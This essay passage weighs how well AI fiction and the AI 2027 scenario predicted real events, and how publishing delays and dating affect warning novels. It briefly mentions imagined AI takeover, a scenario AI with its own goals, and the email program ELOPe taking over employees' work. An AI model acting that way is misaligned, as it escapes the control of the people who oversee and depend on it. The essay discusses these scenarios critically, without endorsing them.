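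Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) scored highest, with 65. Its main characters spend years teaching digital creatures, then have to find money to keep them running after the company that made them collapses. Yu thinks Chiang predicted the business problems well but not the training method, since real developers trained one enormous model on a huge amount of data. *Avogadro Corp*, the novel Kokotajlo recommended in 2022, came fifth with 60. It earned full marks for training data because ELOPe learns from a huge record of emails and their results.

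Older stories were not always worse matches. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) scored 61, one point more than the newer *Avogadro Corp*. In one scene, two people sort jokes to teach a computer what is funny, which resembles how developers now train models on human ratings.

The scores are one reader's opinion, and Yu chose the features with hindsight. The ranking also depends on the weight given to each group of features. The published totals fit roughly 40% for how developers made the AI, 35% for what it could do and 25% for how people used it. With equal weights, *Avogadro Corp* would move from fifth to second among the top five. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, had earlier scored the nonfiction predictions of mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers and found them neither great nor terrible.

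All five of the top stories scored zero for AI that makes research discoveries, a gap that does not depend on the weights. The shortest current timelines rely on this ability. Readers could learn a good deal from these stories about living with AI, but they would not learn to expect AI that speeds up its own development. Yu also found no work from before 2017 that clearly described the rapid move from popular chatbots to agents that discover new mathematics.

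### *AI 2027* against events

Because *AI 2027* gives dates for its events, readers can check it more exactly than most novels. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published by AI Futures Project, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

| What the authors predicted for 2025 | What happened |
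|---|---|
| A score of 85% on a leading coding test by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| A lead of 3–9 months for the top company | The lead was 0–2 months |
| AI agents that can order food or fill in spreadsheets, but that few people use | Companies released such agents, and few people used them |

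The most important shortfall was in how much AI sped up AI research, since the rest of the plot depends on it. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author told a critic that the figure was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI had been helping, not about how fast that help was growing.

By August 2026 the gap had narrowed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put reality at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If METR is right, the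 measure that had lagged in February was five months ahead of the scenario in November. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given such a speed-up a chance of under 4%.

METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it describes the 80% figure as a guess.

In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster who had worked on the project's timelines reviews the scenario, which he found far-fetched when it came out. A year later, he saw many parallels with real events. In the scenario, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported the same of its Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the political plot also came true in an altered form. In the scenario, officials push out individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary instead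 declared the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a judge then blocked the declaration. China, which has a leading role in the scenario, had done little that was publicly known. The forecaster moved his estimate of when AI will be able to outdo the best human programmers from 2032 to 2031.

He also warned that a story can't be scored properly because nobody can count how many of its details were right. The writers never expected them all to be accurate. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they had thought the particular goals they gave their AI were only 10% or 20% likely, because any specific guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. The takeover is set several years from now, so that prediction can't be tested yet.

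### Whether a missed date harms a warning

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecast behind *AI 2027* had slipped. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts was 2028, and it had since moved to the end of 2030. But AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the team had never been confident about 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year when they published the scenario, but their median dates were already somewhat later.

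Kokotajlo's forecasts soon became earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. In November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A novelist who had started a book in January based on the longer forecast would have had to reconsider it before the end of the year.

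A forecast isn't necessarily wrong if the most likely year for an event passes without it. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a 16% chance of happening in 2028. The forecast then includes an 80% chance that 2027 passes safely. If it does, and the year brings no news that AI progress is slowing, the chance for 2028 rises to 20% (16 out of the remaining 80), the same as it had been for 2027.

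Newspaper readers are unlikely to do this calculation. Someone who remembers only "2027" may treat a quiet 2027 as proof that the warning was foolish and ignore the next one. No study seems to have measured whether the January headlines had that effect. Gallup found that Americans were more likely in 2026 than in 2025 to think AI did more harm than good, so any damage did not stop public concern from growing, though many other events in that time could have affected opinion.

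If a novelist sets an AI takeover in 2045 so that the book won't date quickly, readers may conclude that they have twenty years to prepare. Leaving out the year avoids both problems, but the story loses the urgency that a specific date provides. In fiction, though, a missed date may do little harm if the story's ideas don't depend on it. People kept reading *Nineteen Eighty-Four* after 1984 because George Orwell's account of surveillance and political lying was not tied to the year.

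### How long a novel takes to reach its readers

A novel that warns of a catastrophe has to reach readers before the catastrophe happens. Suppose a novelist starts in January 2027 and takes 12 months to write the book, the publisher takes 18 months to release it, and the book takes another 12 months to reach most of its readers. It would not have reached most of them until mid-2030, 42 months after the novelist started.

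These numbers are illustrative, but the publishing delay is realistic. Katsu was finishing her revisions about a year before *Incarnate* appeared. Olsberg was much faster because he published *Virtua* himself, sharing the draft in January and releasing the book on 25 May. Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024 and put it online 15 months later, and it reached a large audience within weeks. The table compares how many months such routes take with the time until a catastrophe three years away.

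| Route | Writing | Publishing | Finding readers | Total | Months left out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel from a publisher | 12 | 18 | 12 | 42 | None (6 too late) |
| Self-published novel | 12 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 8 |
| Online scenario | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Online short story | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 32 |

Readers then need time to act. Even with *WarGames*, which interested the president, more than 15 months passed between the screening and the directive. If a response to a story about AI took 15 months, the self-published novel would also miss the deadline, while the online scenario would meet it with five months to spare.

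The delay hardly matters on longer timelines. If the catastrophe came in 2040, the novel from a publisher would have more than nine years to influence people after finding its readers, though its picture of daily life in 2027 would be out of date by 2040. A present-day setting fits better when the catastrophe is nearer, but a novel then has less time to influence people.

This weakens the argument for setting a conventionally published novel in the present. Nobody knows which timeline is right, but if a catastrophe comes within three years, a novel begun now will have no effect, whatever its setting. The novel can help only if the catastrophe comes later, and by then daily life will probably have changed more. Novelists who want to depict the last year before a catastrophe accurately should therefore imagine a world somewhat different from today's. They may still prefer the present for other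 reasons, such as its familiarity.

Writers who publish online can describe current events and correct their work when things change, whereas a novelist can't revise copies that people have already bought. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. Their latest forecast came out five days after METR's report, according to the dates in a Chinese news article (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* also helps by giving each of the scenario's predictions its own page, with evidence for and against it.

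But an unknown writer could post a short story online within a month and then wait years for anyone to notice it. A publisher can offer editing, publicity and a place in bookshops, where people who never look for writing about AI might come across the book.

### Whether contemporary fiction escapes dating

Contemporary fiction contains no forecast that could prove wrong, but it can still date by leaving something out, as the 2022 story about a lecturer would have. A 2024 novel about a programmer who writes every line of code by hand might seem like a period piece to readers in 2026. By April of that year, Kokotajlo and his co-authors were describing an explosion in the usefulness and popularity of coding agents. A novelist who had tried to avoid this problem by naming the latest AI product could have chosen one that went out of date, as Sora did.

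Ruth's scheduling assistant has no brand name, which helps keep the story from dating. A writer can also state the year, since later events can't falsify a truthful account of spring 2026. William Gibson's three novels about the recent past were slightly out of date from the start. But a novelist who sets the story in 2026 can't claim that it shows humanity's last year, unless humanity ends almost at once.

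The motives in a story about AI may go out of date more slowly than the technology. The insurance company in *The Machine Is Learning* wants software that cuts its costs, and companies still want that in 2026, though the software has improved enormously since the novel came out in 2020. A story about people who keep using a system they distrust, because stopping would let a rival get ahead, could stay relevant through several generations of models.

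Technical predictions about AI can age better than social ones. When Collier went through Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions with him, many of the technical ones had held up. Kokotajlo had expected developers to shift from building bigger models to making models work for longer before answering, and he had foreseen the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. His social predictions did worse. He had thought AI propaganda would drive American liberals and conservatives onto entirely separate technology by 2026, but both still use much the same services. He suggested that one reason was that the politics of technology companies had changed since 2021, when they seemed firmly on the left.

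Older science fiction also misjudged who would welcome AI. In *Justice for Dr. Pulaski*, ADH (2026) reconsiders a doctor in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* who doubts that the android Data is a person. The blogger used to resent her on Data's behalf but now thinks she has a point. ADH argues that in a typical novel from the 1970s or 1990s, conservatives would have distrusted thinking machines while progressives defended their rights. In 2026, many of AI's supporters are cultural conservatives, and many of its critics are young and progressive. These are one writer's impressions, and ADH acknowledges that the camps are not so clear-cut and that AI is unpopular with voters of both parties.

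A novelist who wants a story to last should therefore be more confident about what people want than about which side they will take on AI. Ruth's manager will probably still want to save money in 2030, but nobody can say whether the manager's party will support or oppose AI.

### Le Guin's reply

The novelist Ursula Le Guin rejected judging science fiction by its forecasts: "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." Yu quotes this line with approval but still scores the stories on their forecasts. Yu is more interested in how people might live in an imagined situation than in whether it comes about. Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can’t Predict the Future* (2026) also rejects prediction as the test, and adds that the genre has an "abysmal record" at it.

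On this view, readers can still learn from Heinlein's joke-telling computer how odd it is to explain humour to something that has none, although nobody has built such a computer on the Moon. *Avogadro Corp* also remains a good description of how employees let a useful program take over their work, even if no email software ever behaves like ELOPe.

The reply is a weaker defense of fiction that is meant as a warning. Kokotajlo and his colleagues can't use it at all, because they state on the website that their goal is predictive accuracy. A novelist can use it to excuse a wrong year, a forgotten product or an election that went the other way. But a novel written to warn people about an AI takeover also depends on the claim that one could happen. If that claim is false, the warning is mistaken, however well the book describes its characters.
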